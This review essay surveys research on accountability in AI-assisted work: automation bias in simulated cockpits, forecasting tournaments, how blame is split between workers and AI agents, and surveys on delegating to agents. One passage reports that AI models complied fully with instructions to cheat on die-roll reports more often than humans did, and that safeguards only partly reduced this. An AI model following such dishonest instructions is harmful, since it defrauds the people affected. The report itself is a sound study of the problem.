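Many researchers have favoured process accountability because they worry that answering for results makes people anxious and ties them to their earlier choices. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested this view in a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. Participants estimated the probability of events such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise each forecast until the question closed.

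The researchers gave 1,850 people the same 90-minute training and randomly assigned them to three kinds of accountability. They scored one group only on accuracy and another on process. Half of the process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources, and half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the participants' written reasoning. In the third, hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

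Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. A 75% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.125. The middle column below shows the score for each group's average forecast, and the last column shows how often reading a participant's reasoning led another forecaster to revise a forecast.

| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that led to a revision |
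|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Outcome and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who were accountable only for results were freer to try new methods and drop those that failed. Feedback could also explain part of the gap. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but did not get detailed accuracy scores until the season ended.

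The tournament provides weaker evidence that accountability is better than none. Forecasts from a separate group without accountability scored 0.411 on average, compared with 0.282 for a similar group that answered for outcomes. But the group without accountability also received no training or feedback, and Chang and colleagues describe it as randomly assigned in one passage and not randomly assigned in another. The missing training may not have mattered much, since another untrained group that answered for outcomes scored 0.269. The missing feedback is a bigger problem, because people who never learn how their forecasts turned out have little chance to improve.

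Forecasters also had clear questions and frequent results, while an accounts manager may never hear about a wrong payment. She can't learn much from outcome accountability unless somebody looks for her mistakes. Process accountability may have a different benefit at work, because forecasters held accountable for process wrote reasons that readers found more persuasive. When readers revised their forecasts, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the reasons.

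### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability in a simulated flight with an automated aid. According to Wilkins and to Kupfer and colleagues, students checked the aid's recommendations more and made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

This was a better result than the same research group got from gentler measures. In its experiment with one- and two-person crews, a second crew member, an order to check and a "Verify" prompt had all failed to reduce errors detectably. Students who are ordered to check may not expect anyone to ask whether they did, but students who have to account for their accuracy expect questions. However, Wilkins notes that a researcher acting as an authority figure was present in the earlier accountability experiments.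 Some of the effect may therefore have come from that person's presence, and office workers seldom have a supervisor beside them.

Pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated routes where they could make both kinds of error. Imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. But in a further analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more.

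Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, which could explain the extra checking. Suppose 20 careful pilots check the automation 90% of the time and 20 less careful ones check it 50% of the time. The careful pilots all say they feel accountable, and the others do not. If researchers hold a random half of the 40 accountable and this has no effect, both halves will check about 70% of the time. If the researchers instead group the same pilots by how accountable they feel, one group will check 90% of the time and the other 50%, even though holding pilots accountable did not change how often they check.

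Checking could also lead people to report that they felt accountable. A pilot who answers a questionnaire after a flight may remember checking everything and conclude that she must have felt accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early report that people who perceived themselves as accountable were less prone to the bias, has the same problem.

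Accountability may still matter to professionals, despite the pilots' results. Pilots may already feel strongly accountable on every flight, in which case a researcher's instruction would add little. Students in a laboratory start with less at stake, so the same instruction could affect them more.

### Weak aids and cooperative games

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) asked 52 students to identify targets in simulated combat with help from an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the 60% aid made more errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

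Accountable students may have caught more of the weaker aid's mistakes. They may also have relied less on both aids, which would make the aids' reliability matter less but lose some of the better aid's help. An accounts manager who is held accountable could likewise distrust a good agent so much that she gains little from it. The result could also be partly chance, since there were only 52 students in four conditions.

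Wilkins found only two earlier experiments on accountability and automation, by Skitka and colleagues and by Shah and Bliss, and evidently missed the study of pilots. He tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is present. Forty students played a 16-minute game in which they and a computer agent each ran a hospital and could lend each other staff. Half of the students expected an expert to interview them afterwards about their strategy. The others heard that a broken hard drive had prevented the researcher from collecting data.

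| Average result | Expected an interview | Believed no data was collected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients the student treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |

Students who expected an interview lent more staff to the agent, which treated more patients as a result. But the students treated fewer patients themselves, and the difference in the total was not statistically significant. They may have lent more because they guessed that an interviewer would approve of cooperation. The other students thought that nobody would see any record of what they did, so being recorded might have been enough to change behaviour without an interview. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, apparently a later account of the same experiment, adds that the accountable students took more time.

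### Warning people about errors or telling them they are responsible

In the personnel selection experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people, most of them psychology students, used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Both times, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

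Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Time on interview transcripts, second job | Correct choices out of five, first and second job |
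|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 15 seconds | 4.10 and 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 32 seconds | 4.39 and 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 18 seconds | 4.16 and 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased checking on both measures in the table, while the notice of responsibility did not. But the warning had a significant effect on only 4 of the 18 measures of checking. The notice may have had a small effect that an experiment of this size could not detect.

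Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices, probably because the task was too easy. Even people with basic instructions chose more than four of the five best applicants on average. But people who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than people with basic instructions did (4.26 compared with 3.72 out of 5), apparently because they had checked more.

The warning may have worked better than the notice because it gave people a reason to expect mistakes. The notice cited a law and a duty but didn't indicate whether the dashboard was likely to be wrong. This explanation fits the crew experiment, in which teaching students about typical errors reduced commission errors. Kupfer and colleagues also note that people in experiments expect researchers to evaluate them, so even those given basic instructions may have felt responsible. A notice at work might have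 more effect on employees who had assumed nobody was monitoring them, or less on those who see the same notice every morning.

### When accountability increases reliance

Accountable people may also decide that following the machine is safest. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, and the others were reporting its value on a business loan application. The researchers expected the second group to feel more accountable because a lender would review the application.

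After giving a first estimate, participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final estimate. The advice was always 6% below their first estimate. The researchers measured reliance by the *weight of advice*:

(first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice).

For example, someone who starts at $300,000, receives advice of $282,000 and settles on $291,000 has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates fell within $5,000 of the sale price.

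| Adviser and purpose | Weight of advice without accuracy figure | Weight of advice with accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Human, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Without an accuracy figure, people relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not specifically predicted this. They suggest that people expect others to see an algorithm as objective, which makes its advice easier to defend. In a further experiment with loan applications, people preferred the algorithm more strongly when their goal was to be objective than when it was to be accurate.

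Following the advice also meant reporting a lower value, which could protect a loan applicant from being accused of exaggerating. But applicants gave less weight to equally low advice from a human, so caution can't fully explain their preference for the algorithm.

The accuracy figure made loan applicants rely more on the human but not on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that accountable people paid more attention to the 10% of cases the algorithm got wrong. This explanation is less certain, because the evidence that the figure affected reliance on the algorithm differently in the two settings was marginal.

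The experiment is a mild test of accountability. Applicants rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44 for people deciding whether to sell. No lender questioned them, and they earned $1 whatever they wrote. The researchers also did not measure checking, so greater reliance on the algorithm does not necessarily mean that people examined the evidence less. Still, the result is a warning for companies that expect accountability to make staff more sceptical. An accounts manager may find "the system approved it" easier to defend than her own judgement.

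### Few experiments with generative AI

Very few experiments have varied accountability among people who use generative AI or AI agents. The trials with doctors and the experiments on permission requests from 2025 and 2026 varied the advice, the warnings or the information on the screen, but not whether people had to explain their decisions. The performance-pay study by Greiner and colleagues came closer, but its participants did not have to justify their choices.

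The older findings may not apply well to agents, because accountability gives a manager a stronger reason to check an agent's work but does not make checking easier. Students in the simulated cockpit could check an instruction at a glance, whereas an agent's mistake may not be visible in the result.

### Why the results differ

Some of the differences probably come from who people answer to. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. The loan applicants may have relied on the algorithm because they thought a lender would like it, and the students in the hospital game may have shared staff for a similar reason. An accounts manager who answers to a director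 impatient with delays might check less than she would if she answered to nobody.

People also adjust their behavior to what their audience judges. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings had risen from the previous year. The managers made earnings grow steadily by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at a cost to the company. Similarly, a manager who answers only for wrong payments could escalate every doubtful one to the purchasing department. Judging her by process instead might encourage her to open documents without reading them. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can turn into a bureaucratic ritual.

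Kupfer and colleagues suggest their notice may have failed because accountability helps when people answer for the process but not when they answer for the outcome. This explanation fits poorly with the flight experiment, in which answering for accuracy reduced errors, and with the forecasting tournament. It also doesn't fit their own notice well, since it told people they would have to explain their reasoning.

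Whether people can check the answer may matter more. The students in the flight simulator could look at their gauges, while the house owners had details of comparable sales but no way to find the true value. When accountable people can't verify an answer, they may look for one they can defend. This could explain why accountability reduced the students' reliance on automation but increased the house owners', although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

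A company can't find out whether accountability has improved checking just by asking its staff how responsible they feel. The pilots who felt accountable did check more, unlike those who merely had accountability imposed on them. But the people who read Kupfer and colleagues' notice did not check significantly more, even though they were more likely to say that they had checked because they felt responsible (3.50 compared with 2.64 out of 5). In Wilkins's game, students who expected an interview behaved differently even though they felt no better prepared to justify their decisions.

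## Who is blamed when AI-assisted work goes wrong

How closely an accounts manager checks her AI agent's payments depends partly on how much blame she expects if one is wrong. Some philosophers worry that nobody will deserve the blame, while the anthropologist Madeleine Elish has warned that the worker closest to the system may be blamed anyway. In experiments, people usually divide the blame between the human and the AI. They tend to hold a person more responsible when she shares a task with an AI than when she shares it with a colleague, but less responsible as the AI does more of the work.

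### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about its behaviour and could control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and the operator decides when to use it. But a learning machine changes in ways that neither of them can predict. Matthias concluded that when it causes harm, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, although people still want to blame somebody.

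*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) separates four meanings of "responsibility": role, causal, legal and moral. An accounts manager has role responsibility for the payments she signs off, because checking them is her job. Her causal responsibility, or actual contribution to the outcome, may be slight if an AI agent matched the invoice, picked the supplier's record and set the amount. The paper attributes the responsibility gap to the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between a person and an advanced system. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) raises the same worry about teams of people and AI, for example if a logistics algorithm causes a supply chain to fail.

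The main reply to Matthias is that someone chose to use the machine. A director who lets an agent pay bills of any size can be responsible for a double payment he didn't foresee, because he knew that agents make mistakes and could have set a limit. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also argues that our existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover such cases. The reply is convincing when someone was careless. If the company tested the agent thoroughly, set sensible limits and had bad luck, perhaps nobody is at fault, but that is also true of many accidents that don't involve AI.

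Blame may also be hard to assign because too many people could be responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, cite Kiener's idea of responsibility abundance, in which having several possible culprits makes it impossible to assign blame clearly. A double payment that involves a manager, an engineer, a vendor and a purchasing clerk fits Kiener's description better than Matthias's.

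### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the discussion afterwards focused on their errors, and less on the automation that had left them poorly prepared.

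Matthias was writing about who deserves blame and Elish about who receives it, so both could be right about the same accident.

One objection to Elish is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. The pilots of flight 447 made serious mistakes, and a manager who signs off payments has agreed to look at them. If nobody could blame her for a payment she never opened, she would have less reason to check them. Elish's idea of a crumple zone also leaves unclear how little control a person must have before it is unfair to blame them. A reasonable test is whether a careful person in the same position could have prevented the harm.

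The public does not seem to apply this test consistently. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants read about an accident and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were, and whether the driver could have taken control in time. People blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. The manager with 300 payments due by five o'clock may be in a similar position, since she can stop any payment but has no time to read them all.

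Some office workers describe something close to a crumple zone. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), an essay on AI agents at work, discusses interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. AI systems had become "arbiters" in their jobs, and the workers had to explain and defend the systems' decisions and answer for outcomes they no longer decided. By contrast, Aghion and Tirole's superior, who endorses a proposal without investigating it, keeps the right to overrule it.

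Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. Explaining a decision is also different from taking the blame for it. A bank clerk who has to tell a customer why the system refused a loan has an unpleasant conversation, but may face no consequences if the refusal turns out to be wrong.

Companies could make the problem worse by naming one employee as the "owner" of each agent. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of an expert panel assembled by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group agreed that governance which treats agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail. Amit Shah, one of the panellists, said that calling an agent autonomous allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The essay replies that naming an owner may simply move the blame to an employee who did not design the system and had little power to stop it. (Courts and regulators also look for a responsible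 human, according to a legal report quoted in IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* (2025).)

### Sharing a mistake with an AI

In four online experiments with about 1,800 participants, Nyilasy and colleagues tested how people divide responsibility for an error. Each participant read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. The bank found that the team had made an error, but nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it.

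Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the person's responsibility relative to the partner's. Some imagined being that person, while others judged an employee in the story. The last column is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Error (number of participants) | Who is judged | Responsibility when paired with an AI | Responsibility when paired with a colleague | Effect size |
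|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (302) | Oneself | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Falsified financial information (602, with the next row) | An employee | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Loans too large to repay (296) | Oneself | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending (601, with the next row) | An employee | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

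People consistently put more responsibility on a human who worked with an AI than on one who worked with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues call this *AI-induced human responsibility*. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. Even when people blamed the employee most, they still put roughly a third of the responsibility on the AI.

They also disagreed more about the AI. In the experiment on falsified information, ratings for the two human employees clustered near the middle (standard deviation 10.8), presumably because nothing distinguished them. When the partner was an AI, the ratings varied about twice as much (standard deviation 22.7). A worker who uses an AI may therefore find it harder to predict how a particular boss will react.

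Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect arises because people see an AI as having less autonomy. The AI works within limits that others have set, so people expect the human to question it and overrule it if necessary. In the experiment with 602 people, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the human's average score. But participants rated autonomy just after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

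The sliders also did not let participants blame the bank, the vendor or whoever had set up the team. A person who accepts being "responsible" may only mean that catching the error was part of the job, not that anyone deserves a penalty. The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses and analyses, although the effect appeared in all four experiments.

If penalties were proportional to these ratings, a shift of this size could change how a worker behaves. Suppose the accounts manager shares the cash forecast with a colleague and her exposure to a mistake is 0.4. In the cost model, she doesn't check the forecast at that level. If she shares it with an AI instead, and her responsibility rises from 51 to 65, her exposure becomes 0.51, just above the point at which checking becomes worthwhile.

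### When more AI means less blame

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* seems to contradict these results. Each participant read a randomly assigned version of a legal decision, and the versions differed in how much AI was involved. The more the AI was involved, the less responsible participants held the human and the more responsible they held the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues compared having an AI partner with having a human one, while the legal experiment varied how much of the work an AI did. An accounts manager who delegates a forecast to an AI agent might therefore be blamed less for an error than if she had written the forecast alone, but more than if she had written it with a colleague.

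In the cost model, fear of blame makes her keep the forecast rather than delegate it only if she expects much harsher treatment for the agent's mistakes than for her own. The legal experiment suggests that onlookers would treat her less harshly for the agent's mistakes. Workers may still expect the reverse, or their bosses may be less forgiving than the experiment's participants. But the experiment is some evidence against a general rule that people get more blame for an AI's errors than for their own.

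A person who supervises an AI closely may give up some of this protection. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible and more deserving of punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. The pattern was the opposite for other parties who might be liable. A manager who answers every permission request may therefore attract more blame than one who lets the agent run, even if she prevents more mistakes. If so, a worker who wants to avoid blame has a reason to supervise less, unless her employer treats the lack of supervision as a fault in itself.

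Calling a system AI also affects how people divide responsibility. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked participants to rate the responsibility of drivers and their cars' warning systems. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system when it was AI-powered, but not when it was purely mechanical. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that people are more likely to blame AI systems for mistakes at work when companies present those systems as employees.

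Earlier studies that directly compared blame for humans and machines had mixed results, so a single rule is unlikely to cover every case. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it. It also describes an experiment about a military strike that could kill a terrorist but might also kill a child. People held a human drone pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

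### Responsibility without extra punishment

Moving a slider costs nothing, so it may be a poor guide to what people would do to a real worker. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could spend some of their own money to punish other participants. Humans and an AI first wrote advice that encouraged either selfish or generous behaviour. Participants then made a real decision, with or without reading some of this advice. The evaluators learned what these participants had done before choosing whether to punish them.

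The evaluators hardly punished generous behaviour. They punished selfish behaviour less when the person had been advised to be selfish, and more when the person had been advised to be generous, than when there had been no advice. They considered selfish people more responsible when the advice they followed came from an AI rather than a human, but did not punish them more.

Leib and colleagues had predicted that people who followed selfish advice from a human would be punished less, because the human adviser would take some of the blame. The result suggests that the extra responsibility in the bank experiments might not lead to heavier penalties at work. But evaluators had to spend their own money to punish a stranger, whereas a finance director who cuts a manager's bonus saves the company money.

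The harsher punishment for ignoring good advice could matter more to a worker. If the accounts manager overrules the agent and is wrong, her director may blame her more than if the company had no agent. She can point to the agent's recommendation if she approves its mistake, so she would have a reason to defer to it even when she doubts it. However, the evaluators were judging selfishness, and people may be more forgiving of an honest error.

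Pointing to an AI's advice has not been a reliable defence for lawyers. Leib and colleagues cite cases in which lawyers were fined $1,000 to $15,000 for relying on it. In October 2024, an attorney submitted documents containing false information. An investigation found that he had used AI tools, and a judge recommended a $15,000 fine. These cases don't show whether a lawyer who trusted a careless human assistant would have been fined less.

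### How bosses and onlookers see the user

A boss who sees only the result may misjudge what the worker contributed. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) paired participants so that one made decisions with the help of an automated system while the other watched. Both formed similar views of how capable the person and the system were, but the observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging how much the person had contributed. The people doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations.

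Suppose the invoice agent judges 99% of bills correctly and the manager, working without it, judges 90% correctly. If she can't tell which of its judgments are wrong, her best strategy is to accept them all. When a bad payment goes through, the director sees that she approved it and may conclude that she was careless. By Fok and Weld's strategy standard, her reliance was appropriate. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may hold people responsible for bad outcomes even when those people were right to trust the system.

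*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports that, on average, participants rated their own responsibility and another person's the same way. Those who were accurate at the task gave the other person an average responsibility rating of 4.0 with an accurate system and 5.2 with a less accurate one. Using the system themselves may have taught participants how little a person adds to a good one. If so, directors might judge their staff more fairly after doing the same work with the system.

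Managers also seem to disagree about blame in practice. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reported that managers in a Wharton study were split and said it was unclear who should answer for failures as companies gave AI systems more autonomy. The study appears to be the survey behind Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report*, which Wharton researchers and the research firm GBK Collective published on 13 October 2026 after surveying 1,416 leaders and employees at US companies.

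In the same survey, 67% of companies used agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let agents act autonomously (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026). At most of these companies, a person probably still had some say over what an agent did, and others could blame that person when it failed. This offers a clue to why people might disagree about who is to blame.

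Leaders were also more likely to believe that employees received adequate AI training (78%, compared with 56% of entry-level and mid-level employees). A leader who thinks the training was adequate may blame the worker for misusing an agent, while the worker may blame the company for never explaining how to use it.

### Whether delegation shields people from blame

People can avoid some blame by delegating to another person. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this in groups of four. One member could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and a second member and 1 each to the other two. He could also let the second member choose. Afterwards, the members who had no say could pay to take points from others.

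Most of the punishment fell on whichever member chose the unequal split, even when the first member had delegated the choice to the second. People seemed to understand that delegating would shift the punishment, and the prospect of punishment made them more willing to delegate.

An AI agent is a less obvious shield against blame. The second member in the experiment gained from the unequal split and could lose points for choosing it, whereas an invoice agent has no bonus to lose. A director who wants to penalize someone for an error has to choose a person or accept the loss. Leib and colleagues cite research by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms. This suggests those managers expected less protection from an algorithm.

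Yet in Leib and colleagues' own experiment, selfish advice reduced punishment, with no difference between human and AI advice. The decision-makers received advice but still made the choice themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have been punished if they had delegated it, as Bartling and Fischbacher's participants could. A closer test would let people delegate an unfair choice to either a person or an AI and compare the punishments.

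Delegating to AI may also make it easier to behave badly. Köbis and colleagues (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025) asked people to report die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to delegate the reporting to a machine by giving it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than 20% were honest.

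People cheated less when they had to give the machine explicit rules about what to report. Leib and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the work, explain that choosing a goal or a set of training examples is more ambiguous, which gives people an excuse. Similarly, a manager who would never tell an agent to pay small suppliers late might tell it to "protect our cash position" without asking how.

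Köbis and colleagues also found that AI models were much more likely than human agents to follow instructions to cheat fully. Task-specific safeguards reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A human subordinate can prevent harm by refusing a dishonest request, and the possibility that they might later testify about it can deter the boss from asking.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about blame. Participants had no boss who might punish them, so fear of other people's reactions probably can't explain why they cheated more when they delegated. More likely, delegation made it easier for them to avoid blaming themselves.

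### Blame from others and blame from oneself

*Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper about creative work with AI, separates how answerable people feel for a result from how much an audience blames them. A worker can, for example, feel guilty about a mistake that nobody notices, or feel innocent of one that gets her fired. The paper predicts that people will feel less answerable for a result if they had little influence over it, particularly if they see the AI as an intentional contributor, even though their assigned duties do not change.

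In the last of Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, some participants judged themselves and others judged an employee in the same situation, so the two sets of judgments can be compared directly.

| Partner | Responsibility people gave an employee | Responsibility people gave themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 64.1 | 55.6 | 8.5 |
| Colleague | 55.1 | 45.3 | 9.8 |

People judged themselves more leniently than they judged an employee, by about the same amount with either partner. In both cases, they assigned more responsibility to the person when the partner was an AI. So a worker who thinks she and the agent were almost equally at fault may find that other people put nearly two-thirds of the responsibility on her.

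These participants had made no mistakes and lost nothing by accepting responsibility. People with something to lose may accept less of it. In the experiment on loans too large to repay, participants who felt that the situation threatened their self-worth took less responsibility. In the Work AI Institute's *The Work AI Index* (2026), published by the software company Glean, 28% of US workers blamed their own mistakes on AI. One of the report's examples is a financial analyst who sends his finance director an AI summary without opening the source file, then blames the tool when three figures are wrong.

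Leib and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt they shared responsibility as much with an AI adviser as with a human one. Kupfer and colleagues extend the idea of diffusion of responsibility to tasks that people share with automated systems. A worker could therefore feel less responsible because an AI agent is involved, whether or not her boss sees her as less responsible.

Self-blame can still affect how carefully the accounts manager checks. Suppose she expects a €1,000 error to cost her €300 in lost bonus, an exposure of 0.3. On that basis, she would send the forecast unchecked. If she would also feel guilt equivalent to losing another €300, her total exposure is 0.6 and she would check it. But suppose the agent makes the forecast feel less like her own work, and her guilt falls to the equivalent of €100. Her exposure is then 0.4 and she stops checking, even though her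 director's view of who is responsible has not changed.

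## Whether unclear accountability leads people to hand over more or less

When a company hasn't said who is responsible for its AI agent's mistakes, workers have to guess. Those who fear being blamed might keep more tasks for themselves, while those who expect someone else to be held responsible might delegate more and check the agent's work less. The evidence that fear of blame reduces delegation comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell AI agents. The main evidence for the opposite effect is an experiment with managers in finance and human resources, which supports only the prediction that workers check less, not that they delegate more.

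### How both predictions can be true

In the cost model, the accounts manager sends the agent's cash forecast unchecked if her exposure is below 0.5, checks it between 0.5 and 8, and prepares it herself above 8. If nobody has told her who answers for the agent, her exposure depends on how likely she thinks the director is to blame her. Suppose she would lose her job if blamed for a €1,000 error, which would cost her €10,000. If she thinks the chance of blame is 4%, her exposure is 0.4 and she doesn't check the forecast. At 10% her exposure is 1 and she checks it, and at 90% it is 9 and she prepares the forecast herself.

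The same silence about who is accountable can therefore have opposite effects on different people. Suppose 100 managers know that they face a 10% chance of blame, so all of them hand over the forecast and check it. Their company then replaces the agent and doesn't say who answers for the new one. Twenty managers now think the director will almost certainly blame them, so they stop handing over the forecast, which fits the first prediction. Another 20 assume he will blame the IT department, so they still hand it over but stop checking it, which fits the second. The other 60 carry on as before. The average cost to the company rises from €30 to €48 per forecast.

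Workers with the same exposure can also behave differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026) models a rational worker who chooses whether to delegate and whether to verify, and finds that tiny differences in the ability to verify can lead to very different behaviour. For example, two accounts managers might both have an exposure of 0.6. The first catches 80% of the agent's errors, so checking costs her €26 in total, compared with €30 for sending the forecast unchecked. The second catches only 60%, so checking would cost her €32 and she sends the forecast unchecked.

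*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) examines a similar conflict between workers and employers. An AI system is jagged if it does well on some tasks and badly on others that look much the same. In the model, delegating saves the worker effort but exposes the organisation to errors. The organisation wants her to delegate only if it gains on average, but she delegates unless its expected loss exceeds the value of the effort she saves. Jaggedness widens this gap because an AI's benchmark score then overstates how reliable it will be in her own work. But workers may also respond by delegating only what they know to be safe. They may then never discover what else the system can do, and can keep holding back long after it has improved.

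People sometimes delegate to avoid responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman note in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* that people often hand self-interested decisions to other people for this reason. Nyilasy and colleagues cite work by Steffel and colleagues (2016) in which people delegated choices to evade accountability. A worker who expects the same protection from delegating to an AI may not get it, given how people divided responsibility in the bank experiments.

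The cost model also treats an uncertain risk of blame as if its probability were known. Many people dislike unknown odds and may act as if blame were more likely than they would say it is. That would lead them to delegate less.

### What Asana's survey found

The most widely reported evidence that workers hold back comes from Asana, which sells work management software. According to HR Dive, it surveyed 2,025 office workers in the US and UK in August 2025. *Workers Want to Hand Over a Third of Their Jobs to AI* and The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work* give figures for the two countries combined. Greenberg's *Workers Expect AI to Take On a Third Of Their Workload* gives different figures as if they covered the whole sample, but Electronic Specifier's *Workers keen to delegate to AI but trust lags behind adoption* shows that they come from the 1,021 UK respondents.

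The US column below is an estimate of workers' answers, inferred from the combined figures by assuming that Asana counted every respondent equally.

| | Combined | UK | US (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work for agents today | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| Expected share in a year | 34% | 32% | 36% |
| Expected share in three years | 43% | 41% | 45% |
| Consider agents unreliable | 62% | 64% | 60% |
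| Say nobody is responsible for agents' mistakes, or don't know who is | 33% | 39% | 27% |
| Organisations that have provided training | 38% | 32% | 44% |

Mark Hoffman, who leads the research at Asana, said that employees "hesitate to hand over meaningful tasks" when nobody is responsible for mistakes. The totals don't show this, because the people who were unsure about accountability may not be the ones who hesitated. An average of 27% would result if people who could name nobody responsible delegated 15% of their work and the rest delegated 33%, which would fit the first prediction, but also if the figures were 35% and 23%, which would fit the second.

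The published figures allow only a comparison between countries. US workers seem to have been more certain about who answers for mistakes and more willing to delegate, which fits the prediction that unclear accountability leads people to delegate less. But they also had more training and thought agents were slightly more reliable, and either difference could explain a four-point gap.

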